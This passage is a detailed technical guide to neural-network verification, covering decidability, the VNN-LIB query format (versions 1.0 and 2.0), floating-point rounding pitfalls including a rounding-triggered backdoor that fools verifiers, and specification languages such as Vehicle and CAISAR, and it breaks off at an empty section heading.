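Albarghouthi and Bollig disagree about whether the problem is decidable for smooth activation functions. Albarghouthi states that it becomes undecidable once formulas contain functions such as the exponential, cosine or logarithm. That is true for cosine, but Bollig describes the exponential case as an open problem, first raised by Tarski. Bollig's notes also present a proof by Isac and colleagues that Tarski's problem is equivalent to deciding NNL for networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. The lecture notes are the better guide for these networks.

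A recurrent network reads a sequence one vector at a time and keeps a hidden state between steps. If the sequence has a fixed length, one can unroll the network into an ordinary one with a copy for each step, and the results above apply. If sequences can have any length, even the simple question of whether the network gives any sequence a score of at least 1/2 is undecidable.

Bollig proves this in two stages. First, a recurrent network can imitate a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between states at random, by storing the probability of each state in its hidden state. Second, such an automaton can encode Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. The problem is to decide, given two lists of strings, whether picking the same positions from both lists, in the same order, can produce the same combined string. The proof builds an automaton whose acceptance probability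 p is exactly 1/2 when the two combined strings match. A second automaton accepts with probability p(1 − p), which reaches 1/4 only when p = 1/2, so deciding whether its acceptance probability can be at least 1/4 would solve Post's problem.

Verifiers for recurrent networks therefore cannot settle every case, but they can prove some properties. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) look for an invariant, a condition that stays true at every step, to reduce the problem to one about an ordinary network. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), the specification is a finite automaton, and the property is that the automaton accepts every string the network accepts. For example, a finite automaton can describe a condition that all valid XML documents must meet, though it cannot describe the set of valid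 documents exactly.

The notes define transformers but offer no specification language for them. Bollig leaves open what a useful specification would look like.

### Choosing between the two texts

Albarghouthi's book is for first-year graduate students and advanced undergraduates, and requires no background in deep learning or verification. It has dozens of worked examples but no exercise sections. Bollig's notes come from a course taught in 2023/24 and require readers to be comfortable with proofs, automata and complexity classes. They contain 16 exercises, four with solutions. One solution gives NNL formulas for seven properties, including sorting, fairness, robustness and equivalence, and is a useful reference.

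A newcomer should start with chapters 3 and 5 of the book, which cover the language and its translation, then read section 3.2 of the notes for quantifiers and fairness. The book's age matters little for this purpose, but it matters more for the account of what verifiers can handle, which in 2021 was about 100,000 ReLUs for exact methods and a million neurons for approximate ones.

Neither text explains how to choose a radius. The book uses 0.1 per pixel, and the notes leave the radius open. The notes also measure Manhattan distance, the sum of the changes to all pixels. In an image with 784 pixels, the book's precondition allows a total change of 78.4, so the notes' formula with a radius of 0.1 is a far weaker property. Neither robustness formula keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so the user has to add 0 ≤ xi ≤ 1 to rule out counterexamples that are not valid images.

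Both texts also take the set of inputs as given, and do not discuss which data points to choose or how to scale them to match the network's training data. If a network expects pixel values from 0 to 1 and the specification uses 0 to 255, a proof covers inputs that the network will never receive. Neither text shows how to write a formula in a file that a verifier can read.

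## VNN-LIB: the standard format for queries

Most verifiers read the formula for a property from a file in VNN-LIB, the format VNN-COMP has used since its second edition in 2021.

A complete query consists of an ONNX file, which contains the network's layers and weights, and a VNN-LIB file, which contains constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. The verifier looks for an input that, together with the network's output for it, satisfies every constraint. SMT-LIB, the older format for general satisfiability solvers, puts the whole problem in one file, so the network would appear there as a long formula like the one in Albarghouthi's textbook. Roy and colleagues prefer two files because the verifier then works on the same ONNX file that people deploy. The disadvantage is that the meaning of a VNN-LIB file depends on the meaning of ONNX, which nobody has defined precisely.

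### A query in version 1.0

For the two-neuron network from the first section, robustness at (0.8, 0.2) with radius 0.1 looks like this:

```
; inputs within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.2)
(assert (and (<= 0.7 X0) (<= X0 0.9)))
(assert (and (<= 0.1 X1) (<= X1 0.3)))
; violation: class 1 does not win
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The operator comes before the values it applies to, so `(<= 0.7 X0)` means 0.7 ≤ X0. Numbering starts at zero, so X0 is the first input and Y0 is the score of class 1. A solution must satisfy all the assertions together. No solution exists, so the answer is unsat and the property holds.

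The last assertion describes a violation because VNN-COMP treats every file as the definition of a counterexample. The format's own designers described it differently. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) present the output constraints as a "safe zone" that the outputs must stay in. Their example is a cruise-control network that suggests an acceleration based on the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance to it. For all realistic inputs, the acceleration must lie between −3 and 1. (The sentence below their formula gives the range as −1 to 3.) A competition file would need the opposite constraint:

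```
(assert (or (< Y0 -3.0) (> Y0 1.0)))
```

Copying the safe zone into the file unchanged leads to the mistake of the forgotten negation described in the first section.

Variable names are another source of confusion. Demarchi and colleagues require them to match the names in the ONNX file, whereas Roy and colleagues describe a convention in which input names start with X and output names start with Y. For images, Demarchi and colleagues allow either one index per dimension or a single running number. They define the running number as "row-major", which means counting along each row in turn, but the formula they print counts down the columns. In a grid with two rows and three columns, counting from zero, the second element of the top row is number 1 by their definition but number 2 by their formula. This mistake would attach one pixel's bounds to another in a robustness query, but it would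 go unnoticed in a query that gives every pixel the same bounds.

### The faults of version 1.0

These inconsistencies are possible because version 1.0 has no formal syntax, which both Cordeiro and colleagues and Roy and colleagues criticise. Each team of tool developers wrote its own parser, and the parsers accept slightly different files. Even descriptions of its arithmetic differ. Cordeiro and colleagues place version 1.0 within linear arithmetic, while Ladner and colleagues report that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints. Roy and colleagues write that it had the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0, which can multiply variables together, but elsewhere they list non-linear arithmetic among version 2.0's new features.

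Version 1.0 also lacks a formal semantics, which would define the mathematical problem each file represents. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier solves the right problem, or that a program generating VNN-LIB files translates its input correctly. Version 1.0 has no precise numeric types either, so a file doesn't specify whether the verifier should treat the network as a function on real numbers or on the rounded numbers a computer uses.

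A VNN-LIB 1.0 file can describe only one network with one input and one output, and it cannot refer to the values of hidden neurons. For properties that compare runs, users therefore merge two copies of the network into a single ONNX file, as with the self-composition described in the section on property catalogues. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then has no indication that the two halves are identical, so it cannot reuse bounds from one half for the other. They also object that the merged file is not the one people deploy.

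VNN-LIB files can also be very long. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, robustness for an image network with 792 inputs and ten classes takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the file, including 1,584 constraints for the lower and upper bounds on the inputs. The format has no way to write "every pixel" or load an image from a dataset, so a script has to write out each file. The user also has to negate the property by hand, with the risks described in the first section.

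### Version 2.0, part by part

Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* on 14 December 2025, along with parsers for C++, Python and Julia. By the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version 2.0 file. Each version 2.0 file must contain, in order, a line with the version number, one or more network declarations, and the assertions.

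A declaration gives the network a name and lists its inputs and outputs. Here is one for a network that detects objects in the pictures from two cameras:

```
(declare-network detector
  (declare-input left float32 [3,224,224])
  (declare-input right float32 [3,224,224])
  (declare-hidden code float32 [1,128] "encoder_out")
  (declare-output score float32 [1,10]))
```

Each variable has a name, a numeric type and a shape. The type `float32` is a 32-bit floating-point number, the default in most machine-learning software, and the shape `[3,224,224]` describes a picture with three colour channels and 224 by 224 pixels. The user specifies the ONNX file when starting the verifier rather than in the declaration, and the verifier matches inputs and outputs by their order. The names in the query can therefore differ from those in the ONNX file, and the query still works after someone renames the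 network's parts or exports it again.

Matching by order has a drawback that Roy and colleagues do not discuss. If a query lists `right` before `left`, the type checker reports no error, because both have the same type and shape. The verifier then applies the constraints for one camera to the other.

The `declare-hidden` line lets a query refer to a value inside the network, for instance to constrain the code that an encoder passes to a decoder. The text in quotation marks is the name of that value in the ONNX file, so a query with hidden values can stop working if re-exporting the network changes the names.

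For several networks, the author writes several declarations. Two optional lines describe how they are related:

- `(equal-to f)` means that the declaration uses exactly the same model as `f`. This is the line for monotonicity, global robustness and individual fairness.
- `(isomorphic-to f)` means that the network has the same structure as `f` but may have different weights, as after retraining.

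Both lines let the verifier apply what it has deduced about one network to the other. A declaration with such a line may only refer to a declaration without one, so a third copy has to refer to the original, not the second copy.

The assertions can use "and", "or", six comparisons (<, ≤, >, ≥, =, ≠), addition, subtraction and multiplication. Square brackets select an element, so `left[0,10,20]` is the value of the first colour in row 10 and column 20, again counting from zero. The two sides of a comparison must have the same type, as must the terms of a sum or product, because the standard does not convert between types. This limits `isomorphic-to`, which Roy and colleagues recommend for comparing a network with a quantised version that computes with shorter numbers. The rules allow the two networks to have different types, but no assertion can compare their outputs if the outputs have different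 types.

Assertions may combine inputs, outputs and several networks, which removes some of the workarounds in earlier sections. To check that a controller's output Y never exceeds its first input, the author can write the violation `(> Y[0] X[0])` without adding an output to the network. The two-step control loop from Bollig's lecture notes becomes two declarations of the controller and one assertion,

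```
(assert (== B[0] (+ (* 0.9 A[0]) U[0])))
```

where A is the state at the first step, U the controller's output there, and B the state at the second step. Even the energy of Albarghouthi's pendulum is now expressible, since `(* w[0] w[0])` is the square of the angular velocity.

Few verifiers are likely to support all of this, so the standard names subsets of the language, called logics, and defines a command-line interface for verifiers to report which features they support. Developers can adopt the new format without handling non-linear arithmetic or multiple networks straight away.

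An assertion still compares single numbers, and the author must give an index for every dimension, so there is no way to write "every pixel". A robustness query for a 28 by 28 image needs 1,568 bounds, as before. The author must also still negate properties by hand, because the language has neither "not" nor "implies".

### Network theories

To define the meaning of a query, Roy and colleagues had to deal with ONNX, which has no formal semantics and changes with each release. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation for convolution, one of the most common layers, contains no formula, only the statement that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output.

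The solution is a list of everything about a network format that the definition of VNN-LIB relies on. Roy and colleagues call this list a *network theory* and write it as Ψ. It has to supply

- the numeric types, and the set of values that each type contains;
- the types and shapes of a model's inputs, outputs and hidden values;
- a rule for when two models have the same structure;
- the function that a model computes for each of its outputs and hidden values;
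- the results of comparisons and arithmetic on numbers of each type.

With Ψ in place, the definition of a query is short. Given the models M, the query is satisfiable if

∃X: a1 ∧ a2 ∧ … ∧ ak,

where X contains a value for every declared input, a1 to ak are the assertions, and Ψ determines the outputs and hidden values that M computes from X. Otherwise it is unsatisfiable. If a future version of ONNX adds a new 8-bit number type, someone has to update Ψ, but VNN-LIB itself stays the same.

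Each version of the ONNX operator set has its own theory. The verifier can read the version from the ONNX file, so the query does not name it. If a query involves two files with different versions, the verifier should report an error. Someone comparing a network from 2023 with its replacement may therefore have to re-export the old one so that the versions match.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant. Agda rejects definitions that do not fit together, which makes contradictions between the syntax, the typing rules and the semantics much harder to overlook. *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026) is the archived version of this code. Developers can use it to prove that a program reads or writes VNN-LIB correctly. However, the code does not define what a given ONNX network computes, which is left to Ψ. A working group began to define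 a safety-related subset of ONNX in 2024 but had not announced a release date by 2026. Until someone completes such a definition, the semantics of a query about an actual ONNX file will not fully specify what the network computes.

Several of the paper's printed examples leave out the version line that the grammar requires, and one calls its second network `f-copy`, although names may contain only letters, digits and underscores. Anyone who writes a query by hand should run it through one of the official parsers before trusting a verifier's answer.

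### A complete example: monotonicity in income

Suppose a bank's network calculates a credit score from three inputs: income, debt and years in the current job, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The bank requires that a higher income never lowers the score if everything else stays the same. For applicants a and b within the permitted ranges,

∀a, b: b0 > a0 ∧ b1 = a1 ∧ b2 = a2 ⇒ f(b) ≥ f(a).

This property compares two runs of the network, so the query declares the network twice. The query keeps the conditions on the left of the arrow and negates the right side, which becomes f(b) < f(a).

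```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network loan
  (declare-input A real [3])
  (declare-output score_A real [1]))

(declare-network loan_copy
  (equal-to loan)
  (declare-input B real [3])
  (declare-output score_B real [1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0] 0.0) (<= A[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[1] 0.0) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[2] 0.0) (<= A[2] 1.0)))
(assert (<= B[0] 1.0))

(assert (> B[0] A[0]))
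(assert (== B[1] A[1]))
(assert (== B[2] A[2]))

(assert (< score_B[0] score_A[0]))
```

The first group of assertions keeps both applicants within the permitted ranges. Applicant B needs only an upper limit on income, because the second group makes B's income higher than A's and B's other two values equal to A's. The last assertion describes the violation, in which B earns more but gets a lower score.

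Take a network that computes

score = ReLU(income − debt) + 0.5 × years.

Neither term can fall when income rises, so the answer is unsat. This means that if two applicants in the permitted ranges have the same debt and years in the job, the one with the higher income never gets the lower score. The answer allows equal scores, and it does not cover incomes above the top of the scale.

Now suppose that training has also produced a small penalty for very high incomes, −0.5 × ReLU(income − 0.8). For applicants who earn more than they owe, the score still rises with income, since the first term grows twice as fast as the penalty. But if debt exceeds income, the first term is zero and only the penalty changes. The answer is now sat, and one counterexample is

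- A = (0.85, 1, 0.5), with a score of 0.225;
- B = (0.95, 1, 0.5), with a score of 0.175.

A tester who tried only applicants with moderate debts would not have found this.

A useful check is to run the query again without its last assertion. That version only requires two applicants who differ in income, so the answer should be sat. An unsat answer would point to a mistake such as the swapped bounds in the first section.

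### Real numbers or rounded ones

All the variables in the loan query have the type `real`, although the bank's computer will round every number. This type lets a verifier ignore the rounding and analyse the idealised network, but the query's author accepts the risk of a wrong result. If the variables have `float32` or another ONNX type instead, the query is about the rounded computation. A query must use `real` for all its variables or for none. Roy and colleagues allowed `real` because many existing verifiers reason over real numbers and would otherwise not comply with the standard.

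The choice can change the answer to a monotonicity query. The activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases over the real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that it does decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. For x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but for a number about 0.000003 larger it is roughly 0.93749994. For a network consisting only of this function, the correct answer is unsat with the type `real` and sat with `float32`. In version 1.0, two verifiers could disagree about such a query without either having a bug.

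This drop is too small to affect any loan decision. Szász and colleagues show that a network can be designed to make rounding matter much more. 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The output of a neuron that computes this sum therefore shows which precision the network is running in. They added such a neuron to a digit classifier and connected it to a backdoor that changes the network's predictions. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with one precision and 0.11% with the other.

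Other versions of the backdoor detect the order of the additions, which also affects rounding. One was active in five of the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size that Szász and colleagues tried. On the same graphics card and software, accuracy was 0.11% when the network processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images as robust. All ten set-ups failed on the precision backdoor. All ten passed on the simplest order backdoor and failed on the hardest, though the hardest was never active in the eight environments. On an order backdoor of intermediate difficulty, which was active in one environment, four passed and six failed. The verifiers had bounded the real-valued network correctly, but the deployed network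 behaved differently.

The problem appears less serious in networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which uses exact arithmetic but assumes that the network does too. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. The search found no test image with a false certificate at the radii people use in practice.

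Murray then changed the same networks by adding a bias of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel and the certifier's calculation barely changes, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The digit network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. The network for clothing images had 204 false certificates, and the one for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, had 370, or 7.9% of its certificates. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

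Rounding can also invalidate a counterexample. Manino and colleagues translated two sets of VNN-COMP benchmarks into C programs and checked whether the known counterexamples still worked. For 2 of the 208 violated properties, none of the known counterexamples did. This is only about 1%, but the networks came from ordinary benchmarks and were not built to deceive a verifier.

On this evidence, `real` is a reasonable choice for a network from a trusted source if the property holds by some margin, but a poor one for a network from someone who might gain by hiding a backdoor.

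### Why `float32` does not yet solve the problem

The obvious remedy is to declare the variables as `float32`, but few tools can answer such a query. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers, which check C programs and account for rounding. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes per program, the tools answered 11% of cases correctly and 3% wrongly on average. CBMC solved the most, with 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Of the 331 programs that came from VNN-COMP, CBMC solved 80 and the other tools none. Results have not improved steadily since then. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

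The prospects are better for robustness alone. Murray presents a certifier that calculates how much rounding can change the outputs for any input within the radius, then requires the winning class to lead by enough to withstand both the rounding error and the change in input. It takes milliseconds per input and rejects every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted. Except on CIFAR-10, it certifies nearly as many correctly classified images as the version for real numbers. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program used in the experiments does not, and it handles only networks of fully connected layers with ReLU.

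An author can build a similar safety margin into a VNN-LIB query. In the robustness example at the start of this section, changing the violation to `(<= Y[0] (+ Y[1] 0.001))` means that an unsat answer proves a lead of more than 0.001. Class 1 then still wins after rounding if neither score is off by more than 0.0005. The query does not establish that limit, but Murray's method can calculate it. The same margin does not work for monotonicity, because applicants with almost equal incomes should have almost equal scores. The practical option there is to weaken the property by counting only drops of more than 0.001 as violations.

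Declaring `float32` also does not determine the order of additions. ONNX does not specify the order, and graphics cards can change it between runs, but a network theory assigns each model a single function. The network with the order backdoor has no such function unless the theory also fixes the software, the hardware and the batch size. Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier can be sound in practice only if it makes strong assumptions about the deployment environment. VNN-LIB has no place to state these assumptions.

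Negating by hand is also less safe with floating-point types. A computation such as zero divided by zero produces NaN ("not a number"), and every comparison with NaN except ≠ is false. If either score is NaN, "Y[0] is greater than Y[1]" and "Y[0] is less than or equal to Y[1]" are both false, so they are no longer opposites. A verifier could therefore correctly return unsat for a network that sometimes outputs NaN. To count NaN as a violation, the query writer can add `(!= Y[0] Y[0])` and `(!= Y[1] Y[1])` as alternative conditions, since only NaN differs from itself.

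### What version 2.0 still lacks

When a verifier returns sat, anyone can check the answer by running the counterexample through the network. An unsat answer comes with no counterexample, but some verifiers, including Marabou, can produce a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a simpler program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two checkers for Marabou's certificates, one that uses floating-point arithmetic and a slower one that uses exact arithmetic. VNN-LIB has no standard format for certificates, so a checker for one verifier's proofs will not generally work for another's. Roy and colleagues have received a proposal to add a standard format.

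Another proposal would add derivatives to the format. Monotonicity in income could then be stated using one copy of the network, by requiring that the score's derivative with respect to income is never negative. For now, stating it requires two copies and a comparison between them.

VNN-LIB also has no probabilities, so it cannot express the requirement that at most 0.1% of inputs change class. It has no quantifiers either, so, like Albarghouthi's language, it cannot express Bollig's requirement that for every possible output there is an input that produces it.

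Finally, a query cannot refer to a dataset. Checking robustness around 10,000 images takes 10,000 sets of bounds, usually in separate files, and the files don't record which image each one came from or how its pixels were scaled. Cordeiro and colleagues see this as a reason to write specifications in a higher-level language and let a compiler produce the VNN-LIB files.

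## Higher-level specification languages

A higher-level specification language lets the user write a property much as it would appear in a textbook. A compiler then negates the property, writes out the thousands of pixel bounds and produces a query for each image. Cordeiro and colleagues discuss two such languages in detail, Vehicle and CAISAR. Both pass their queries to existing verifiers instead of providing a new verification algorithm.

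### Image robustness in 24 lines

In VNN-LIB 1.0, robustness around a single image takes a couple of thousand lines. Cordeiro and colleagues compare this with a Vehicle specification that covers a whole dataset. Lightly corrected, because the printed version calls a function by the wrong name, it reads:

```
type Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]
type Label = Index 10

@network
mnist : Image -> Tensor Real [10]

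@parameter
epsilon : Real

@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat

@dataset
images : Tensor Image [n]

@dataset
labels : Tensor Label [n]

validImage : Image -> Bool
validImage x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1

boundedByEpsilon : Image -> Bool
boundedByEpsilon p = forall i j . -epsilon <= p ! i ! j <= epsilon

advises : Image -> Label -> Bool
advises x i = forall j . j != i => mnist x ! i > mnist x ! j

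robustAround : Image -> Label -> Bool
robustAround image label = forall p .
  boundedByEpsilon p and validImage (image + p) => advises (image + p) label

@property
robust : Tensor Bool [n]
robust = foreach i . robustAround (images ! i) (labels ! i)
```

The exclamation mark selects an element, so `x ! i ! j` is one pixel. Named definitions such as `validImage` split the property into pieces that a colleague can check separately and reuse. The compiler expands `forall i j`, which ranges over 784 pixels, into a bound for each pixel. It turns `forall p`, which ranges over infinitely many perturbations, into a search for a counterexample.

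The type `Tensor Real [28, 28]` includes the size of the image, so the compiler rejects an index that is out of range or a sum of two images of different sizes. The VNN-LIB version of the paper's example has 792 inputs instead of 784 (28 times 28), which is the kind of error these checks are meant to catch. The `@dataset` lines bind the specification to files that the user names when running the compiler, and `foreach` produces one answer per image.

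### What the Vehicle compiler produces

The user supplies the network, the data and the radius on the command line:

```
vehicle verify \
  --specification robust.vcl \
  --network mnist:mnist.onnx \
  --dataset images:images.idx \
  --dataset labels:labels.idx \
  --parameter epsilon:0.1 \
  --verifier Marabou
```

Vehicle generates a set of queries and a plan for combining their answers. According to *Verifying a specification*, a page of Vehicle's manual, queries often cannot contain "or", so a single property may need many queries. With ten classes, checking robustness can take nine queries per image, one per rival class, which adds up to 90,000 queries for a test set of 10,000 images.

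Compiling also takes time. According to release notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of vehicle-lang*, an early version cut the time to compile image robustness from an estimated 50 years per image to 1.5 seconds. At that rate, compiling for 10,000 images takes about four hours before any verification starts.

If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle translates it back into the terms of the specification. Vehicle also stores the results with a hash (a short fingerprint) of each network and dataset file. A later command can use the hashes to check that the files have not changed, without repeating the proof. However, Vehicle does not detect changes to a network file while verification is running.

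Vehicle can express properties that Marabou cannot check. Bollig's requirement that a network can produce every output takes one line, `forall y . exists x . f x == y`, but Vehicle will not verify it because it mixes universal and existential quantifiers. Vehicle also will not verify properties that multiply two quantified variables. In both cases the compiler identifies the part that caused the problem, which helps because some specifications are over 300 lines long.

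### The embedding gap

Networks usually take scaled numbers, whereas requirements are about metres, doses or yes/no answers. The deployed program therefore contains an encoding function e, which turns real quantities into a vector, and a decoding function u, which turns the network's output back. The program s around them uses u ∘ f ∘ e, meaning that it encodes, runs the network f and then decodes. Cordeiro and colleagues split the proof that the program is safe into three lemmas:

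- Ξ(f): the network has a property Ξ, stated about vectors.
- ∀g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e): any network with Ξ, once combined with its encoding and decoding, has a property Φ, stated about real quantities.
- ∀h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)): any component with Φ gives the whole program the required property Ψ.

A neural network verifier can prove the lemma about f. A proof assistant, in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks each step, suits the lemma about s. Neither tool suits the middle lemma. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues explain in *Vehicle* (2024) that verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary encoding code, and that a proof assistant would require the user to write out a huge property about numbers with no obvious meaning. They call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap.

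Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. Ψ is that the car never leaves the road. The network receives the current reading a and the previous reading b, both in metres from the centre, and outputs a change in velocity y. Φ requires that

|a| ≤ 3.25 and |b| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |y + 2a − b| < 1.25.

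The encoding maps the range from −4 to 4 metres onto 0 to 1, so the network's inputs are x0 = (a + 4)/8 and x1 = (b + 4)/8. The user writes Φ and this encoding in the specification. The compiler replaces a with 8x0 − 4 and b with 8x1 − 4, and produces two queries, both with x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625. One query adds the constraint y + 16x0 − 8x1 ≥ 5.25, and the other adds y + 16x0 − 8x1 ≤ 2.75. If both queries are unsatisfiable, the controller satisfies Φ.

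Suppose someone writes the queries by hand and forgets the scaling, so that x0 and x1 range from −3.25 to 3.25 and stand for metres. A network that computes y = x1 − 2x0 passes, because y + 2x0 − x1 is always zero. But the car's software still scales the readings. When both are 3 metres, the network receives 0.875 twice and outputs −0.875, whereas Φ requires a value between −4.25 and −1.75. The car is at the edge of the road and corrects by only half the required minimum. The verifier's proof is valid, but it doesn't apply to the car because the middle lemma is false.

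This mistake is easy to make when copying from the literature. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) contains a specification for the same car without the scaling step, which is correct only for a network that takes inputs in metres.

Yes/no inputs cause a different problem. Suppose "yes" is 0 and "no" is 1. The usual query allows every x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which includes both valid answers, so an unsat result still proves the property. If the result is sat, however, the counterexample may have x = 0.5, which means neither yes nor no. Cordeiro and colleagues give 0.005 and 0.97 as examples. The exact condition, x = 0 or x = 1, rules this out, but each such input then doubles the number of cases.

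The lemma about the whole program can be stronger than the results of the closed-loop methods described earlier, which cover a fixed number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that a controller satisfying Φ keeps the car on the road however long it drives. The proof is by induction over the wind changes and sensor errors, and it doesn't depend on the network's internals.

The 2026 paper does the same for a simulated device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes five inputs, including the patient's weight and current drug concentration. The property is that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds a safe limit. Marabou proved this for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and a 1,200-line proof in the proof assistant Rocq extends the result to any number of doses. The property only rules out overdoses, so a network that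 never gives the drug would also satisfy it.

### CAISAR and DNNP

CAISAR comes from the French research institute CEA-List and builds on Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. Its users write in Why3's language, WhyML. For example, the requirement that a large network and its compressed version differ by at most delta could have this core:

```
forall x. has_length x 5 ->
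  (forall k. 0 <= k < 5 -> 0.0 .<= x[k] .<= 1.0) ->
  .- delta .<= (large @@ x)[0] .- (small @@ x)[0] .<= delta
```

In CAISAR, the operator `@@` runs a network on an input. The input's length is a condition in the formula rather than part of the input's type, so CAISAR, unlike Vehicle, cannot catch wrong sizes through types.

The two compilers also handle encodings differently. Vehicle rewrites the property and leaves the network alone, whereas CAISAR can move part of the property into the network. For the requirement

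nn2(nn1(x1), x1 + ε) + nn1(x0) > 0,

it builds a new ONNX network with inputs x0, x1 and ε that computes the entire left side. The remaining query is only about whether one output is positive. CAISAR can send queries to nine tools, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou, PyRAT, nnenum and general solvers such as Z3. Specifications with several networks were possible in earlier versions, but the release note from CAISAR lists their translation into queries as a new feature of version 2.0.

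The same method can handle scaling. An engineer can write the ACAS Xu rule from Albarghouthi's textbook with its original limit of 1,500, which corresponds to about 3.991 in the network's units. CAISAR then adds the scaling to the network as extra layers.

*The CAISAR Platform* compares ten ACAS Xu properties in scaled and original units, and the extra layers needed for original units make verification harder. PyRAT settled six properties in scaled units but only two in original units, and ran out of time on the rest. nnenum settled ten in scaled units but only seven in original units because of crashes. Marabou does not support one of the operators that CAISAR adds. Its Python version does, but it returned counterexamples to three properties that are true. Running those counterexamples through the original network would have exposed the error. The verified file also differs from the deployed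 one, which is the objection Roy and colleagues raise against merged networks.

Properties involving several networks were even harder to verify. When the developers compared two networks in this way, with delta set to 0.125, every verifier timed out.

DNNP is the property language of DNNV, a framework that, like CAISAR, aims mainly to let users run different verifiers from one specification. Daggitt and colleagues note that it neither closes the embedding gap nor supports training. Cordeiro and colleagues describe DNNP as lacking quantifiers and strong typing, but readers may want to check this against DNNV's manual before ruling the language out.

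### Turning a specification into a training loss

Vehicle can compile the same specification into a loss function, the number that training tries to reduce. The technique, *differentiable logic*, replaces "true or false" with a measure of how false a statement is. One common version turns a ≤ b into max(0, a − b) and adds up the values of statements joined by "and". For the car, the loss at one pair of readings is then

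max(0, |y + 2a − b| − 1.25).

The faulty controller has a loss of 2.125 − 1.25 = 0.875 when both readings are 3 metres. Training changes the weights to reduce this loss. A user can combine it with the ordinary loss, which measures fit to the data, or use it afterwards for fine-tuning.

Generating the loss and the queries from the same specification avoids a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues found, in which people train for one definition of robustness and verify another. Daggitt and colleagues also proved in Agda that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense".

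A network trained this way can still violate the specification. A "for all" covers infinitely many inputs, but training evaluates the loss at only a sample of them. If the sample misses every counterexample, as random samples often do for the two-neuron network at radius 0.31, the loss is zero even though the property is false. Training may also end with a loss above zero, because fitting the data can conflict with the property. Daggitt and colleagues call a guarantee for trained networks an open problem. Cordeiro and colleagues mention certified training, which gives stronger guarantees for a narrower range of properties. The network must therefore still be verified after training, as the vancomycin controller was.

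### Five features that no tool combines

Cordeiro and colleagues compare eight existing tools on five features. One feature is the *implementation gap*, the difference between the network the verifier analyses and the program that runs, which can arise from rounding, for instance. A tool gets credit even if it only partly addresses a feature.

| Feature | Tools with the feature in 2025 | Later developments |
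|---|---|---|
| Rigorous semantics | Vehicle, CAISAR, CBMC, ESBMC | VNN-LIB 2.0 defines the meaning of queries, though not of ONNX |
| Embedding gap | Vehicle | CAISAR can add scaling to the network |
| Implementation gap | CAISAR, Marabou, QEBVerif, Aster, CBMC, ESBMC | VNN-LIB 2.0 has numeric types; Vehicle specifications still use real numbers |
| Proof certificates | Marabou, CBMC | Vehicle does not yet pass certificates to proof assistants |
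| Training from the specification | Vehicle | used for the vancomycin controller |

No tool had more than three of the five. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had none, so the comparison does not measure speed or strength. The credit to CAISAR for the implementation gap seems generous, because its ACAS Xu tests used 64-bit specifications for 32-bit networks. Its developers suspect that this mismatch caused a further false counterexample, which appeared even in scaled units.

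Vehicle has since become more useful for proofs about whole systems. *Vehicle* (2022) describes export only to Agda, while the version in the August 2026 paper also exports to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. But it still lacks the two features it lacked in 2025. The proof assistants accept the network's property without checking it, although Imandra already has a checker for Marabou's certificates that Daggitt and colleagues hope to connect.

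### The case against another layer

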